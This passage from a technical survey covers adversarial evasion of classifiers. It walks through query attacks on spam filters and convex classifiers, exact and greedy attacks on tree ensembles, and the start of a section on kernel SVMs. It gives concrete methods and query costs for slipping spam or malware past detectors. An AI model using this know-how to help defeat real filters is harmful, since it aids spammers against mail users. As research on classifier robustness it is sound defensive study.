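In the five-word filter from the first example, the ideal message contains "prize" and "transfer", while the accepted email contains "colleague", "invoice" and "meeting" instead, so the two differ by five words. The spammer puts "prize" back, then "transfer", then removes "colleague", and the email gets through each time. Removing "invoice" or "meeting" gets it blocked, so both stay. Three more queries show that no single change can replace these two additions. After eight queries, the spammer has the same two-word solution that someone who knew the weights would have calculated.

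The algorithm can stop before it reaches the minimum number of changes, but it never ends with more than twice that number. Suppose the best attack needs m changes, which together lower the score by at least the required amount G, and the algorithm's current attack uses more than 2m. If undoing any one of these changes would get the email blocked, the others, of which there are at least 2m, lower the score by less than G in total. Some pair of them therefore lowers it by less than G/m. At least one change in the best attack lowers the score by G/m or more, so replacing the pair with that change still gets the email through, and the algorithm has not finished. The full proof also handles changes that the two attacks share.

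Trying every replacement takes many queries. With 100 changes, there are 4,950 pairs, and replacing each pair with each of 23,000 candidate words gives about 114 million possibilities. Lowd and Meek reduced this to about 1.15 million by dividing the changes into 50 pairs, at least one of which must be average or worse. They also skipped any replacement that had already failed.

### The spam experiment

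To measure how much work evasion takes in practice, Lowd and Meek trained two linear filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that recipients had labelled by hand. One used naive Bayes and the other maximum entropy, which for two classes is the same as logistic regression. The filters had almost 290,000 yes/no features, and each blocked 10% of legitimate mail.

The simulated spammer didn't know the full set of features and worked from one of three word lists: 23,000 dictionary words, the 1,000 most common English words in the training mail, or 1,000 random English words. Lowd and Meek ran the attack 1,000 times for each pairing of filter and list, each time starting with one spam message and one legitimate one.

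| Filter and word list | Median words changed | Median cost relative to optimum | Median queries | Maximum queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, dictionary | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Naive Bayes, common words | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Naive Bayes, random words | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Maximum entropy, dictionary | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Maximum entropy, common words | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
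| Maximum entropy, random words | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

The attack did much better than its guarantee, with a cost of only 1.5 times the optimum in the worst run. The number of queries varied far more than the cost. At one email per second, 9,000 queries take two and a half hours, 261,000 take three days and 6.47 million take 75 days. The spammer could test many replacements in parallel, but a mail provider might notice hundreds of thousands of near-identical messages.

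A shorter word list cuts the number of queries by about a factor of ten but requires changing a few more words. The naive Bayes filter took more queries because it had fewer large weights. No single word made much difference, so the spammer needed more changes and had more of them to try undoing.

These figures exclude the runs in which the spammer never found a first feature that mattered, 16.3% for naive Bayes and 27.6% for maximum entropy. While searching for that feature, the spammer could swap only words in the body of the email, and other features sometimes decided the classifier's answer. Lowd and Meek expected that a real spammer could usually overcome this by adjusting the subject line or starting with a different pair of emails.

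### When one class is convex

*Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the real-valued case to any classifier in which one of the two classes forms a convex region. Both classes of a linear classifier are convex. The set of inputs that several linear filters all accept is also convex, as is the set they all block. An anomaly detector that accepts everything within a fixed distance of normal behaviour has a convex accepted class too.

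Learning the whole boundary of a convex region may take an impractical number of queries, because the boundary can be very complicated. Rademacher and Goyal proved in *Learning convex bodies is hard* (2009) that this number grows exponentially with √(D/ε), where D is the number of dimensions and ε is the permitted error. Evasion requires only one good point on the boundary, and Nelson and colleagues showed how to search for it directly.

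Suppose the malicious class is convex and the attacker measures changes to an input by L1 distance, possibly with different weights for different features. The inputs within distance C of the original form a diamond-shaped region with 2D corners, where D is the number of features and each corner changes only one feature. If the classifier blocks every corner, convexity guarantees that it blocks the whole region, so any evading input must be farther than C from the original. If it accepts a corner, that corner is an evading input at distance C.

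Multi-line search uses this test to narrow the range in which the minimum cost can lie. The attacker begins with a cost known to be too low and the cost of a known evading input, then tests the corners at the geometric mean of the two. Once the classifier accepts a corner, the attacker can stop testing at that cost and drop every direction in which it has already blocked one. Convexity guarantees that smaller changes in those directions would fail too. The number of rounds is:

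L = ⌈log₂( log₂(initial gap) / log₂(1 + ε) )⌉

The initial gap is the ratio of the upper limit to the lower one. With a gap of 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the fraction is 9.97/0.1375, or about 72.5, so L = 7. For D = 1,000 features, each round tests at most 2,000 corners, so the whole search takes at most 14,000 queries. Getting within 1% of the minimum would take only three more rounds.

The attacker doesn't need to know the cost limits in advance. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, the longer version of the work, shows how to find a lower limit in O(L + D) queries. An attacker with no accepted example can test the corners at rapidly growing costs, such as 2, 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 times a known lower limit, until the classifier accepts one.

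Nelson and colleagues also propose a variant that needs fewer queries when L is large. In each phase, the attacker runs K steps of binary search in a single direction, then checks the other directions at the resulting lower limit. Either the range shrinks by K steps or the attacker eliminates at least one direction. With K = ⌈√L⌉, the search takes O(L + √L·D) queries, compared with O(L·D) for the basic search.

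The improvement makes no difference in the example above. The variant's explicit bound is L + (⌈L/K⌉ + K + 1) · 2D, or 14,007 queries for L = 7 and K = 3. Getting within a thousandth of a percent of the minimum would require L = 20, and the bound would then be 20,020 queries instead of 40,000, but few attackers need that much precision.

In the worst case, any algorithm needs at least max(D, L) queries, which is 1,000 here. It needs at least L because binary search, the fastest way to narrow a range using yes/no answers, takes L steps. It needs at least D because D or fewer points can't surround the original input in D dimensions, so at least one side remains unexplored, and the boundary there could be as close as the initial lower limit allows. Multi-line search is therefore within a factor of 14 of the best possible worst case in this example.

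These results require real-valued features, since Stevens and Lowd's exponential lower bound applies to binary ones. In deep networks, generally neither class is convex, so query attacks can use the same line searches but without the guarantee.

### Why L2 distance can be so much harder

The corners of the diamond are also useful under L2 distance, but they give a much weaker guarantee. If the classifier blocks all the corners at distance 1, two for each of the D features, the largest L2 ball that fits inside the diamond has a radius of only 1/√D. With 1,000 features, an attacker who tests only the corners may therefore end up at a distance 31.6 times the minimum.

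To see why this is hard to improve, suppose the malicious class is a ball centred on the original input. Every evading input is then at least one radius away. Cutting a thin cap off one side leaves the class convex, but the new flat face is closer to the original input than the rest of the boundary. The attacker can detect the missing cap only by submitting an input that falls inside it, and in high dimensions a cap covers a tiny fraction of the sphere. L1 distance doesn't have this problem because its ball is a diamond, and any flat cut through the diamond removes at least one corner.

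*Query Strategies* proves that, under L2 distance, any algorithm needs at least this many queries in the worst case:

α^((D−2)/2), where α = (1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1)

For 1,000 features and ε = 0.1, the bound is more than 10³⁷⁹ queries. If the attacker accepts twice the minimum cost, it is still more than 10⁶². With ten features and ε = 0.1, it is only about 1,100, so the difficulty comes from the number of features. Under L∞ distance, guaranteeing a cost within any fixed factor below 2 of the minimum also takes exponentially many queries.

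These figures apply to the hardest classifiers with a convex malicious class. An attacker who knows that the classifier is linear can approximate its weights with a line search for each feature, then use the L2 formula to find the best change. A defender therefore can't infer from the bound that a particular convex classifier is hard to evade.

### When the legitimate class is convex

If the accepted inputs form the convex region, testing the corners of the L1 diamond no longer works, because the diamond can touch the region along an edge or a face while all its corners remain outside. But evasion under L2 distance is no longer exponentially hard, because the attacker is now minimising a convex function over a convex region, which is much easier than finding the nearest point outside one.

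*Query Strategies* adapts a randomised algorithm by Bertsimas and Vempala. To test whether some accepted input has cost at most C, the attacker samples points by taking a random walk through the accepted region. If one of them has cost at most C, the test succeeds. Otherwise, the attacker averages the samples to estimate the region's centre, cuts through it with a plane, and discards the side that can't contain a point with cost at most C. Each cut removes at least a third of the volume with high probability. If the remaining region becomes small enough without a success, there is probably no evading input with cost at most C.

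For D features, ignoring logarithmic factors, the algorithm takes about D cuts, D samples per cut and D³ steps per sample, or D⁵ queries in total. With 1,000 features, that is 10¹⁵ queries. The algorithm is formally efficient because the number of queries is polynomial in D, but no one could run it against a real filter of this size.

Later work on optimisation reduced this sharply. Lee, Sidford and Vempala (2017), in *Efficient Convex Optimization with Membership Oracles*, minimise a convex function over an unknown convex region using about D² queries, again ignoring logarithmic factors. They need about D cuts, and estimate the direction of each from about D queries by measuring the distance to the boundary along slightly shifted parallel lines. For 1,000 features, D² is a million. An attacker facing a convex legitimate class has the same problem, though they weren't studying evasion.

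There may be little room for further improvement. Vempala (2026) proved in *A Nearly Quadratic Lower Bound for Linear Optimization over Convex Bodies* that maximising a linear function over an unknown convex region takes at least about D²/log²D queries in the worst case, even if the answer can be off by a factor of two. The result doesn't directly give a lower bound for evasion, which minimises a distance instead of a linear function. It does rule out a general method for convex optimisation that needs far fewer than D² queries.

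An attacker who doesn't know which class is convex can run both searches. Under L1 distance, the total is still polynomial.

### Attacking a whole distribution of inputs

The bounds so far concern a single evading input. In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) ask how many queries an attacker needs to produce a general rule for altering inputs. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the data distribution and the learning algorithm, but not the training examples. After the last query, the attacker must commit to a rule that causes at least half as many errors as the best attack that uses knowledge of the model's weights.

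The main tool is a counting argument. An attacker who receives q yes/no answers can end up with at most 2^q different rules. If each rule works against only one in a million of the classifiers that training might have produced, the attacker needs about 20 queries to choose the right one. Classifiers whose boundaries vary more from one training set to another therefore take more queries to attack.

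They apply this to the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. In their test problem, the two classes lie on parallel line segments of length m, the training set has 2m random points, and the attacker can move an input by a tenth of the distance between the segments. They prove that to come within a certain fraction of the best attack possible with known weights, the attacker needs a number of queries that grows at least in proportion to m. The boundary's shape at each place depends on the nearest few training points, so an attacker who learns it in one place learns almost nothing about it elsewhere. If the defender used a straight line instead, the attacker could find two points on it by binary search and recover the whole boundary, however large the training set.

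This gives little protection to any one input, because a spammer with a single message needs to explore only the part of the boundary near that message.

Głuch and Urbanke also study quadratic networks, which have one hidden layer that squares its inputs. The network learns an ellipsoidal boundary to distinguish points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3. An ellipsoid in D dimensions has on the order of D² parameters, so they expect an attack with about that many queries to be possible, although they don't construct one.

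Their lower bound is on the order of D queries for changes of size about 1/√D. They prove it for a simplified model in which the network's errors form a single cap pointing in a random direction, and they give an attack that matches the bound for that model. Extending the bound to the real network relies on a conjecture that the real network's errors are at least as hard to find as the cap. In 500 dimensions, the number of queries needed could therefore be anywhere from the order of 500 to the order of 250,000.

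### A fixed target and unrestricted queries

All these results assume that the classifier stays the same throughout the attack. A binary search relies on the answers to earlier queries, so if the classifier is retrained halfway through, the remaining range may no longer contain the boundary. If the classifier's answers are randomised, one wrong answer can send the search into the wrong half. According to *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017), Vorobeychik and Li showed that an attacker can efficiently reverse engineer any classifier that is efficient to learn, but that for randomised classifiers the attacker's success depends on the randomisation scheme.

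The attacker also has to know the features and be able to submit any combination of them. Lowd and Meek's spam experiment relaxed the first condition by limiting the spammer to a word list, and in up to 27.6% of runs the attack couldn't start. The second condition is harder to meet in practice. Multi-line search may need to query an input in which one feature has changed by 31.6 units and the other 999 haven't changed, and the attacker may be unable to write an email or build a file with exactly those features.

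The theory also sets no limit on the number of queries and does not account for the risk of being noticed. *Query Strategies* acknowledges that its searches are not covert, because every query is a variation on the input the attacker wants to get past the classifier.

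## Decision trees and tree ensembles

A decision tree classifies an input through a series of tests, each comparing one feature with a threshold. Each result leads to another test or to a leaf, which holds the tree's output. Most practical systems combine many trees in an ensemble. A random forest averages the outputs of trees trained independently. Boosted trees sum the outputs of trees trained in sequence, each trained to correct the errors of those before it.

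Gradient attacks don't work on decision trees because a tree's output stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold, then jumps. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and gives the attacker no direction to follow. An attacker who knows the trees has to search among the leaves instead.

### A single tree

Kantchelian and colleagues illustrate their method on a small tree with two features. The root tests whether x₀ < 2. If true, the next test is whether x₀ < 1; if false, it is whether x₁ < 1. The input (0, 3) scores −2, and the attacker needs a score of at least zero.

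The inputs that reach a leaf form a box, because each test on the path to the leaf limits one feature to one side of a threshold. To find the nearest point in the box, the attacker moves each feature outside its permitted range to the nearest edge of that range and leaves the other features unchanged.

| Leaf | Box | Score | Change needed from (0, 3) | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
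| 1 | x₀ < 1 | −2 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 ≤ x₀ < 2 | 1 | raise x₀ by 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | x₀ ≥ 2, x₁ < 1 | −1 | raise x₀ by 2, lower x₁ by just over 2 | 4 | 2.83 | 2 |
| 4 | x₀ ≥ 2, x₁ ≥ 1 | 2 | raise x₀ by 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Leaves 2 and 4 both have high enough scores, and leaf 2 is closer, so the best attack raises x₀ to 1. Every possible input reaches one of the four leaves, so checking them all also proves that no closer evading input exists. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives an algorithm that finds the closest evading input under the L∞ distance in O(n) time for a tree with n nodes. The algorithm updates the distance on the way down the tree instead of recalculating it at each leaf.

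Vos and Verwer (2020), in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, used this kind of check to measure how well trees withstand an optimal attack. They trained trees of depth 4 on 14 datasets and let the attacker move every feature by up to 0.1. An attack succeeded if any leaf within reach gave the wrong class. Under attack, ordinary trees were 93.0% accurate on a banknote dataset but only 34.0% accurate on a spam dataset. Trees trained with their method, GROOT, reached 94.3% and 87.4%.

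Robust training moved the leaves with the wrong answer further from the input, but a tree of depth 4 has at most 16 leaves, so the robust trees are as quick to attack as the ordinary ones.

### Why an ensemble is harder

Each input reaches one leaf in every tree of an ensemble, and the classifier adds up the leaves' scores. With 100 trees of 16 leaves each, there are about 10¹²⁰ combinations of leaves. Most are impossible, since one leaf may require x₀ < 1 and another x₀ ≥ 2. The attacker has to find a combination whose conditions can all hold at once and whose total score is high enough.

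Kantchelian and colleagues prove that this is hard by translating 3-SAT, the true-or-false puzzle described earlier, into a tree ensemble. Take a puzzle with two conditions:

- Condition 1: a or b or c is true.
- Condition 2: a is false, or b is false, or c is true.

The ensemble has one feature per variable, with a value above 0.5 meaning "true", and one tree per condition. Each tree tests the three variables in turn, and exactly one path through it makes its condition false. The leaf at the end of that path scores −2, the negative of the number of conditions, and every other leaf scores +1.

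| a, b, c | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| false, false, false | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| true, true, false | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| any other values | +1 | +1 | +2 |

With m conditions, an input that satisfies them all scores m. If any condition fails, the score is at most (m − 1) − m = −1. The ensemble therefore gives some input a positive score exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Building the trees takes time proportional to the length of the puzzle, so a fast method for finding positive inputs would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

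In this construction, finding any evading input is hard, even one far from the original. Real attackers rarely face that problem. For example, a spammer can usually find a legitimate email that the filter accepts, and then only has to look for an accepted email closer to the original spam.

Minimising the distance can be hard even for ensembles of stumps, which are trees with only one test. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) reports that Wang and colleagues showed that the hardness result largely carries over to stumps. However, *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) credits Andriushchenko and Hein with an exact polynomial-time method for boosted stumps.

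The two results are consistent because the difficulty depends on how distance is measured. Under L∞, the attacker can change every feature by up to the full budget, and so can choose the best value for each feature separately. Under L1, the features share the budget, and deciding which thresholds to cross is a knapsack problem like the one for words of different lengths.

Chen and colleagues also show that the problem is easy when there are few trees or few features. For K trees with at most n leaves each and d features, an exact search takes the smaller of O(nᴷ) and O((2Kn)ᵈ) steps. With 100 trees of 16 leaves, (2Kn)ᵈ is about 10 million for two features and about 10³⁵ for ten.

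### An exact attack by integer programming

Kantchelian and colleagues find the closest evading input by writing the ensemble as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) and giving it to a general-purpose solver. The program has two main groups of variables. A split variable p is 1 if its test is true and 0 if it is false. A leaf variable l is 1 if the input reaches its leaf and 0 otherwise.

For the tree above, p₀ stands for x₀ < 2, p₁ for x₀ < 1 and p₂ for x₁ < 1. The variables l₁ to l₄ stand for the four leaves. Starting from (0, 3), the number of changed features is 1 − p₁ + p₂, because x₀ has to change if p₁ becomes 0 and x₁ has to change if p₂ becomes 1. The solver minimises this number subject to the following constraints:

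| Constraint | Purpose |
|---|---|
| p₁ ≤ p₀ | If x₀ is below 1, it is also below 2 |
| l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + l₄ = 1 | The input reaches exactly one leaf |
| l₁ + l₂ = p₀ = 1 − (l₃ + l₄) | The first test decides between the left and right pairs of leaves |
| l₁ ≤ p₁ ≤ 1 − l₂ | Leaf 1 needs x₀ < 1, and leaf 2 needs the opposite |
| l₃ ≤ p₂ ≤ 1 − l₄ | Leaf 3 needs x₁ < 1, and leaf 4 needs the opposite |
| −2l₁ + l₂ − l₃ + 2l₄ ≥ 0 | The new score is at least zero |

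The unchanged input has p₀ = p₁ = 1, p₂ = 0 and l₁ = 1. It breaks the last constraint because its score is −2. Setting p₁ to 0 and moving from leaf 1 to leaf 2 satisfies every constraint with one changed feature.

For squared L2 distance, the solver minimises 4 − 3p₀ − p₁ + 4p₂ instead. This gives 1 for leaf 2 and 4 for leaf 4, the squares of the distances in the first table. L∞ distance needs one more variable, an upper limit on the change to each feature, which the solver minimises.

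An ensemble has a set of leaf constraints for each tree, and the last constraint adds up the scores of all the trees. If several trees use the same test, they share one split variable, so the test has the same result in each of them. The attacker can also add constraints for features that depend on each other. For example, one more equation can require that exactly one of K yes/no features is present.

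The program's size grows in proportion to the ensemble, but solving it can take exponential time. The solver first lets the split variables take fractional values, which gives a linear program that is easy to solve and whose solution is a lower bound on the distance. It then picks a variable with a fractional value, fixes it at 0 in one subproblem and at 1 in another, and repeats the process on each. It discards any subproblem whose lower bound is at least the distance of the best solution found so far.

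Most of the solver's value comes from this branching. Chen and colleagues tried skipping it and solving only the fractional version for an ensemble that classifies MNIST images of handwritten digits. The fractional version took 332 seconds per image, compared with 367 for the exact solution, and gave a lower bound of 0.003 when the true minimum was 0.011.

### A greedy attack for changing few features

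Kantchelian and colleagues also propose a faster attack meant to change as few features as possible. At each step, the attacker changes the one feature that raises the score most, and stops once the input evades the ensemble.

The simplest way to choose that feature is to try every threshold in the ensemble and recalculate the whole score each time. If the ensemble has |T| trees and |f| tests in total, one step takes O(|f||T| log(|f|/|T|)) time. Symbolic prediction avoids most of this work. The attacker follows both branches of each test, tracks which feature would have to change, and abandons a path once it would require changing a second feature.

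In the example tree, moving x₀ to between 1 and 2 reaches leaf 2 and raises the score by 3, while moving it to 2 or more reaches leaf 4 and raises the score by 4. The attacker skips leaf 3 because reaching it requires changing both features. After walking through every tree, the attacker sorts the recorded ranges and adds up the gains where they overlap to find the feature and value with the largest total gain.

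With symbolic prediction, one step takes O(|f| log |f|) time, which is faster than the simple method by at most a factor of about the number of trees. Both running times are polynomial, although Kantchelian and colleagues call the improvement exponential. For 1,000 trees with 15 tests each, and ignoring constant factors, the formulas give about 59 million operations for the simple method and 208,000 for symbolic prediction, or about 280 times fewer.

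The attack doesn't always find the fewest changes. It can also get stuck, for example when a tree's score rises only if two particular features change together, because neither change looks useful on its own.

### How tree ensembles compare with other classifiers

Kantchelian and colleagues tested seven models on images of handwritten 2s and 6s. They selected 100 test images that every model classified correctly, then looked for the smallest change, measured by each of the four distances, that would make each model misclassify each image.

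| Model | Test error | Distance measured |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, trained to use few pixels (L1 penalty) | 1.5% | Exact minimum |
| Logistic regression, trained to keep all weights small (L2 penalty) | 1.5% | Exact minimum |
| 1,000 boosted trees of depth 4 | 0.25% | Exact minimum |
| Random forest of 80 trees, depth up to 22 | 0.20% | Exact minimum |
| Two groups of 30 linear classifiers | 0.20% | Exact minimum |
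| Neural network with three hidden layers | 0.25% | Upper bound |
| Support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel | 0.25% | Upper bound |

The two tree ensembles were the easiest models to fool under all four distances, and tiny L1 or L2 changes were enough. They were also among the most accurate. Finding the nearest evading input for a tree ensemble is NP-hard in general, but this does not guarantee any minimum distance between that input and the original.

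The support vector machine appeared to be the hardest to fool, but this part of the ranking is less certain because the attacks on it and on the neural network were not guaranteed to find the smallest change. The comparison between the trees and the linear models is more certain because the solver did find the smallest change for both.

The first logistic regression was also much easier to fool than the second, although both made the same number of errors. Its large weights were concentrated on a few pixels, so small changes to those pixels had a large effect on its output.

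Kantchelian and colleagues then trained a hardened ensemble of 1,000 trees of depth 6. Before adding each tree, they ran the greedy attack on all 11,876 training images, changing up to 28 pixels in each, and added the altered images to the training data with the correct labels. This required more than 11 million attacks, which would have been impractical with the exact solver.

Fooling the hardened ensemble required changing more pixels than fooling any of the seven other models. However, the hardened ensemble was easier to fool than the original boosted trees when changes were measured by L1, L2 or L∞ distance, so training against one kind of change had made the others more effective.

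The model was also much harder to attack optimally. The solver was still searching after a day on a six-core machine, so the researchers gave it the greedy attack's result as a starting point and kept the best solution it found within an hour. An attacker in this position already has an evading input before the solver starts, and needs the long search only to find a closer one or prove that none exists.

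### Faster bounds and faster attacks

Later methods reduce the time by giving up some precision. Chen and colleagues calculate a lower bound on the distance to the nearest evading input. They check whether any input within a given L∞ distance changes the answer, and use ten steps of binary search to find the largest distance for which they can rule this out.

Suppose a feature has the value 6 and the attacker can move it to anything between 4 and 8. Tree A scores 3 if the feature is above 7 and −2 otherwise. Tree B scores 1 if it is below 5 and −4 otherwise. No value is both above 7 and below 5, so the best total the attacker can reach is −1. Adding the best score from each tree separately gives 4, which suggests that the attacker might succeed.

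Chen and colleagues represent the possible combinations of leaves as a graph. Each point is a leaf within reach, and a line connects two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. If every pair in a set of boxes overlaps, they all share a common region, so a combination of leaves is possible when its points form a clique, meaning they are all connected to each other. Checking every clique would take too long for a large ensemble, so the method merges the trees in small groups, finds the possible combinations within each group, and adds up the best score from each group to get a bound. Larger groups give a tighter bound but take longer.

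Zhang and colleagues' attack starts with inputs that already evade the ensemble and moves each one closer to the original input. At each step, it changes the leaf reached in one tree, keeps the leaves in the other trees the same, and accepts the closest result that still evades. Only trees with a threshold that blocks the input from moving closer can help, so there are few options to check. On an MNIST ensemble with 400 trees, the attack considered about 368 options per step and stopped after about 159 steps.

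The table compares the two methods with the exact solver on ordinary boosted trees under L∞ distance. Times are averages per input, and the exact solver's times come from Zhang and colleagues.

| Dataset | Exact solver | Clique bound | Bound as a share of the minimum | Leaf-changing attack | Distance relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.013 s | 0.001 s | 0.99 | 0.001 s | 1.06 |
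| Web spam | 27.5 s | 0.40 s | 0.66 | 0.05 s | 1.25 |
| MNIST, ten digits | 375 s | 5.1 s | 1.00 | 0.24 s | 2.07 |
| Forest cover type | 10 min | 3.4 s | 0.79 | 0.04 s | 1.14 |
| Higgs boson | 52 min | 1.3 s | 0.79 | 0.04 s | 1.00 |

The two papers attacked the same models but used different computers and input samples, so small differences in running time mean little. The gap between the exact solver and the attack is far too large to come from the hardware. On the Higgs data, the attack was about 87,000 times faster and, to the precision reported, found changes no larger than the minimum.

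Zhang and colleagues also attacked ensembles that Chen and colleagues had trained to be robust. On MNIST, robust training raised the average minimum change needed for evasion from 0.014 to 0.270 and the exact solver's time from 6.25 to 20 minutes. It barely affected the time of the approximate attack, which took 0.23 seconds to find a change 7% larger than the minimum.

Attackers without access to the trees do worse. SignOPT, a label-only attack, took 3.7 seconds on the ordinary MNIST ensemble and found changes 14 times as large as the minimum. Each of its steps takes about 200 queries, while a step of the leaf-changing attack takes about as much computation as one query. SignOPT also follows the decision boundary in small steps, and it can get stuck in many places because a tree ensemble's boundary is jagged. Other query-only attacks, such as the genetic search that Xu and colleagues used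 against a random-forest PDF detector, rely on trial and error.

### Searching for the best combination of leaves

*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) introduced Veritas, which can find evading inputs or prove that none exist. It chooses one leaf per tree, in order, and always extends the most promising partial combination. It rates each partial combination by adding the scores of the leaves already chosen to the best score among the compatible leaves in each remaining tree.

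In the two-tree example, Veritas starts with an estimate of 3 + 1 = 4. Choosing the leaf worth 3 in tree A leaves only −4 in tree B, for a total of −1. Choosing the leaf worth −2 in tree A leaves a best score of 1 in tree B, again for a total of −1. Neither total reaches zero, so no evading input exists within the budget.

Veritas never underestimates the best total still available, so its highest estimate is a valid upper bound on the ensemble's score whenever the search stops. It can complete combinations faster, and so find actual inputs sooner, by giving less weight to the estimates for the remaining trees, but the first combination it completes is then no longer guaranteed to be the best.

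Devos and colleagues compared Veritas with the clique method on MNIST ensembles with 50 trees per digit. In 98% of 12,600 calculations, Veritas matched the clique method's best bound in less time, and in 59% it was more than 1,000 times faster. In 99% of cases, it also proved that its answer was the exact minimum distance.

Finding an evading input for a tree ensemble is easier when the attacker can make only small changes, because those changes can reach few of the leaves. Finding the ensemble's highest possible score over all inputs is much harder. The number of reachable leaves is probably one reason exact solvers slow down on robustly trained ensembles, where the nearest evading input is further away and more leaves are within reach.

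### Reusing earlier attacks

Someone who attacks thousands of inputs can also learn from the first few. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (Cascioli, Devos and colleagues, 2024) reports that successful attacks on an ensemble tend to change the same small set of features. In the paper's MNIST and web-spam ensembles, more than 90% of the features each changed in at most 5% of the evading inputs.

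One method attacks a few hundred inputs and counts how often each feature changes. For later inputs, it allows changes only to the features that changed most often, on average 19% of all features. It can then remove every branch that the fixed features rule out, which leaves a much smaller ensemble to search. Any input that evades the smaller ensemble also evades the full one.

Searching only the smaller ensemble made attacks 7.7 times faster on average, and up to 35 times faster, but missed 6.4% of evading inputs on average. A safer version searches the full ensemble whenever the quick search fails. The speed-ups that Cascioli and colleagues report for this version average about 2.8 times over ten datasets, two attacks and two kinds of ensemble.

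The times without any reuse show how practical these attacks had already become. The table gives the total for 10,000 inputs.

| Dataset | Exact solver, boosted trees | Veritas, boosted trees | Exact solver, random forest | Veritas, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover type | 7.7 min | 6.4 s | 5.6 h | 1.1 min |
| MNIST, two groups of digits | 20 min | 1.1 min | 2.7 h | 3.7 min |
| Web spam | 23.7 min | 25.8 s | stopped at 6 h | 12.5 min |
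| Higgs boson | 3.7 h | 1.4 min | stopped at 6 h | 59.8 min |

The exact solver searched for the smallest change, which is harder than Veritas's task of finding a confident mistake within a fixed distance. It still needed only about an eighth of a second per image for the boosted MNIST trees. Zhang and colleagues' solver took 375 seconds on a different MNIST ensemble, which had 200 trees for each of the ten digits.

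Random forests were slower to attack than boosted trees here, but Zhang and colleagues found the opposite for MNIST under L2 distance, where attacking a random forest took 4.6 seconds and attacking boosted trees took 32.5. The number and depth of the trees probably matter more than the training method.

*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) concludes that exact checks require a lot of computation but are generally possible for decision trees, unlike for state-of-the-art neural networks. It recommends that designers consider how long these checks take when choosing a training method.

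### Ensembles designed to be easy to check

Calzavara and colleagues train tree ensembles whose robustness they can check in polynomial time. Their method removes the conflicts between trees that make this check hard for ensembles in general.

Suppose three trees vote on the class, and each tests the same feature, with thresholds of 10, 12 and 17. The feature's value is 11, and the attacker can change it by up to 2. Lowering it to 10 changes the first tree's vote, and raising it above 12 changes the second's, but the third threshold is out of reach. No allowed value changes more than one vote, so the majority is safe even though two of the three trees are vulnerable. Checking each tree separately would not show that the ensemble is safe.

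The thresholds 12 and 17 can't conflict in this way. They are 5 apart, and the values an attacker can reach from any starting point span only 4, so no input is within reach of both. An ensemble is "large-spread" for a budget k if thresholds on the same feature in different trees are always more than 2k apart. Attacks on different trees then use different features, so the attacker can combine them without interference.

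An attacker can find the best attack on a majority-vote ensemble by finding the smallest change that fools each tree, sorting these changes by size, and combining just enough of the smallest ones to fool a majority. If fooling three trees takes changes of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, the attacker combines the first two, for a total of 0.7 under L1, 0.5 under L2 or 0.4 under L∞. With N nodes and m trees, this takes O(N + m log m) time. If the total exceeds the largest change allowed, the ensemble is provably robust. Otherwise, the combined change is an optimal attack.

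Boosted trees are harder because the trees' outputs don't count equally. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an input that reaches a leaf worth 0.2. Adding 1 to the first feature would move it to a leaf worth 0.3, and adding 5 to the second would move it to one worth 0.8. The larger change raises the score more, but the smaller one may be enough when combined with changes in other trees' outputs.

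Under L∞, the attacker can pick the best leaf within reach in every tree, so the check still takes polynomial time. Under other distances, the trees share one budget, so choosing the leaves is again a knapsack problem. This makes the check NP-hard even for large-spread ensembles, but a pseudo-polynomial algorithm works well in practice. These checks were up to two orders of magnitude faster than existing methods on ordinary boosted trees.

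Large-spread ensembles take more work to train. In the 2023 experiments, any two trees from an ordinary random forest had thresholds too close together, so a compatible subset could not simply be selected from the forest. Choosing a large-spread subset of a given size is also NP-hard in general. The training method instead picks trees with few conflicts and moves their thresholds apart, with some loss of accuracy on unaltered inputs.

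The designer also has to choose the budget before training. Thresholds of 12 and 17 are far enough apart for changes of up to 2, but an attacker who can change the feature by 3 can reach both from a value of 14.5, so the fast check no longer applies.

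## Kernel and nearest-neighbour classifiers

Kernel machines and nearest-neighbour rules both classify an input by comparing it with stored training examples. A kernel machine combines the similarities into a smooth score, so an attacker who knows the model can follow the gradient. A nearest-neighbour rule takes a vote among the closest examples, so its output changes in jumps, as a decision tree's does.

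### Scoring by similarity

A kernel support vector machine (SVM) gives an input x the score:

g(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢK(x, xᵢ) + b

The xᵢ are the support vectors, the training examples that the model keeps. Each has a positive weight αᵢ and a label yᵢ, which is +1 for a malicious example and −1 for a legitimate one. The kernel K measures similarity. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel, K(x, xᵢ) = exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), where ‖x − xᵢ‖ is the L2 distance. This kernel equals 1 when the two inputs are identical and falls towards zero as they move apart. A larger γ makes it fall faster, so the kernel is narrower.

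The exponent −γ‖x − xᵢ‖² has the gradient −2γ(x − xᵢ), so by the chain rule:

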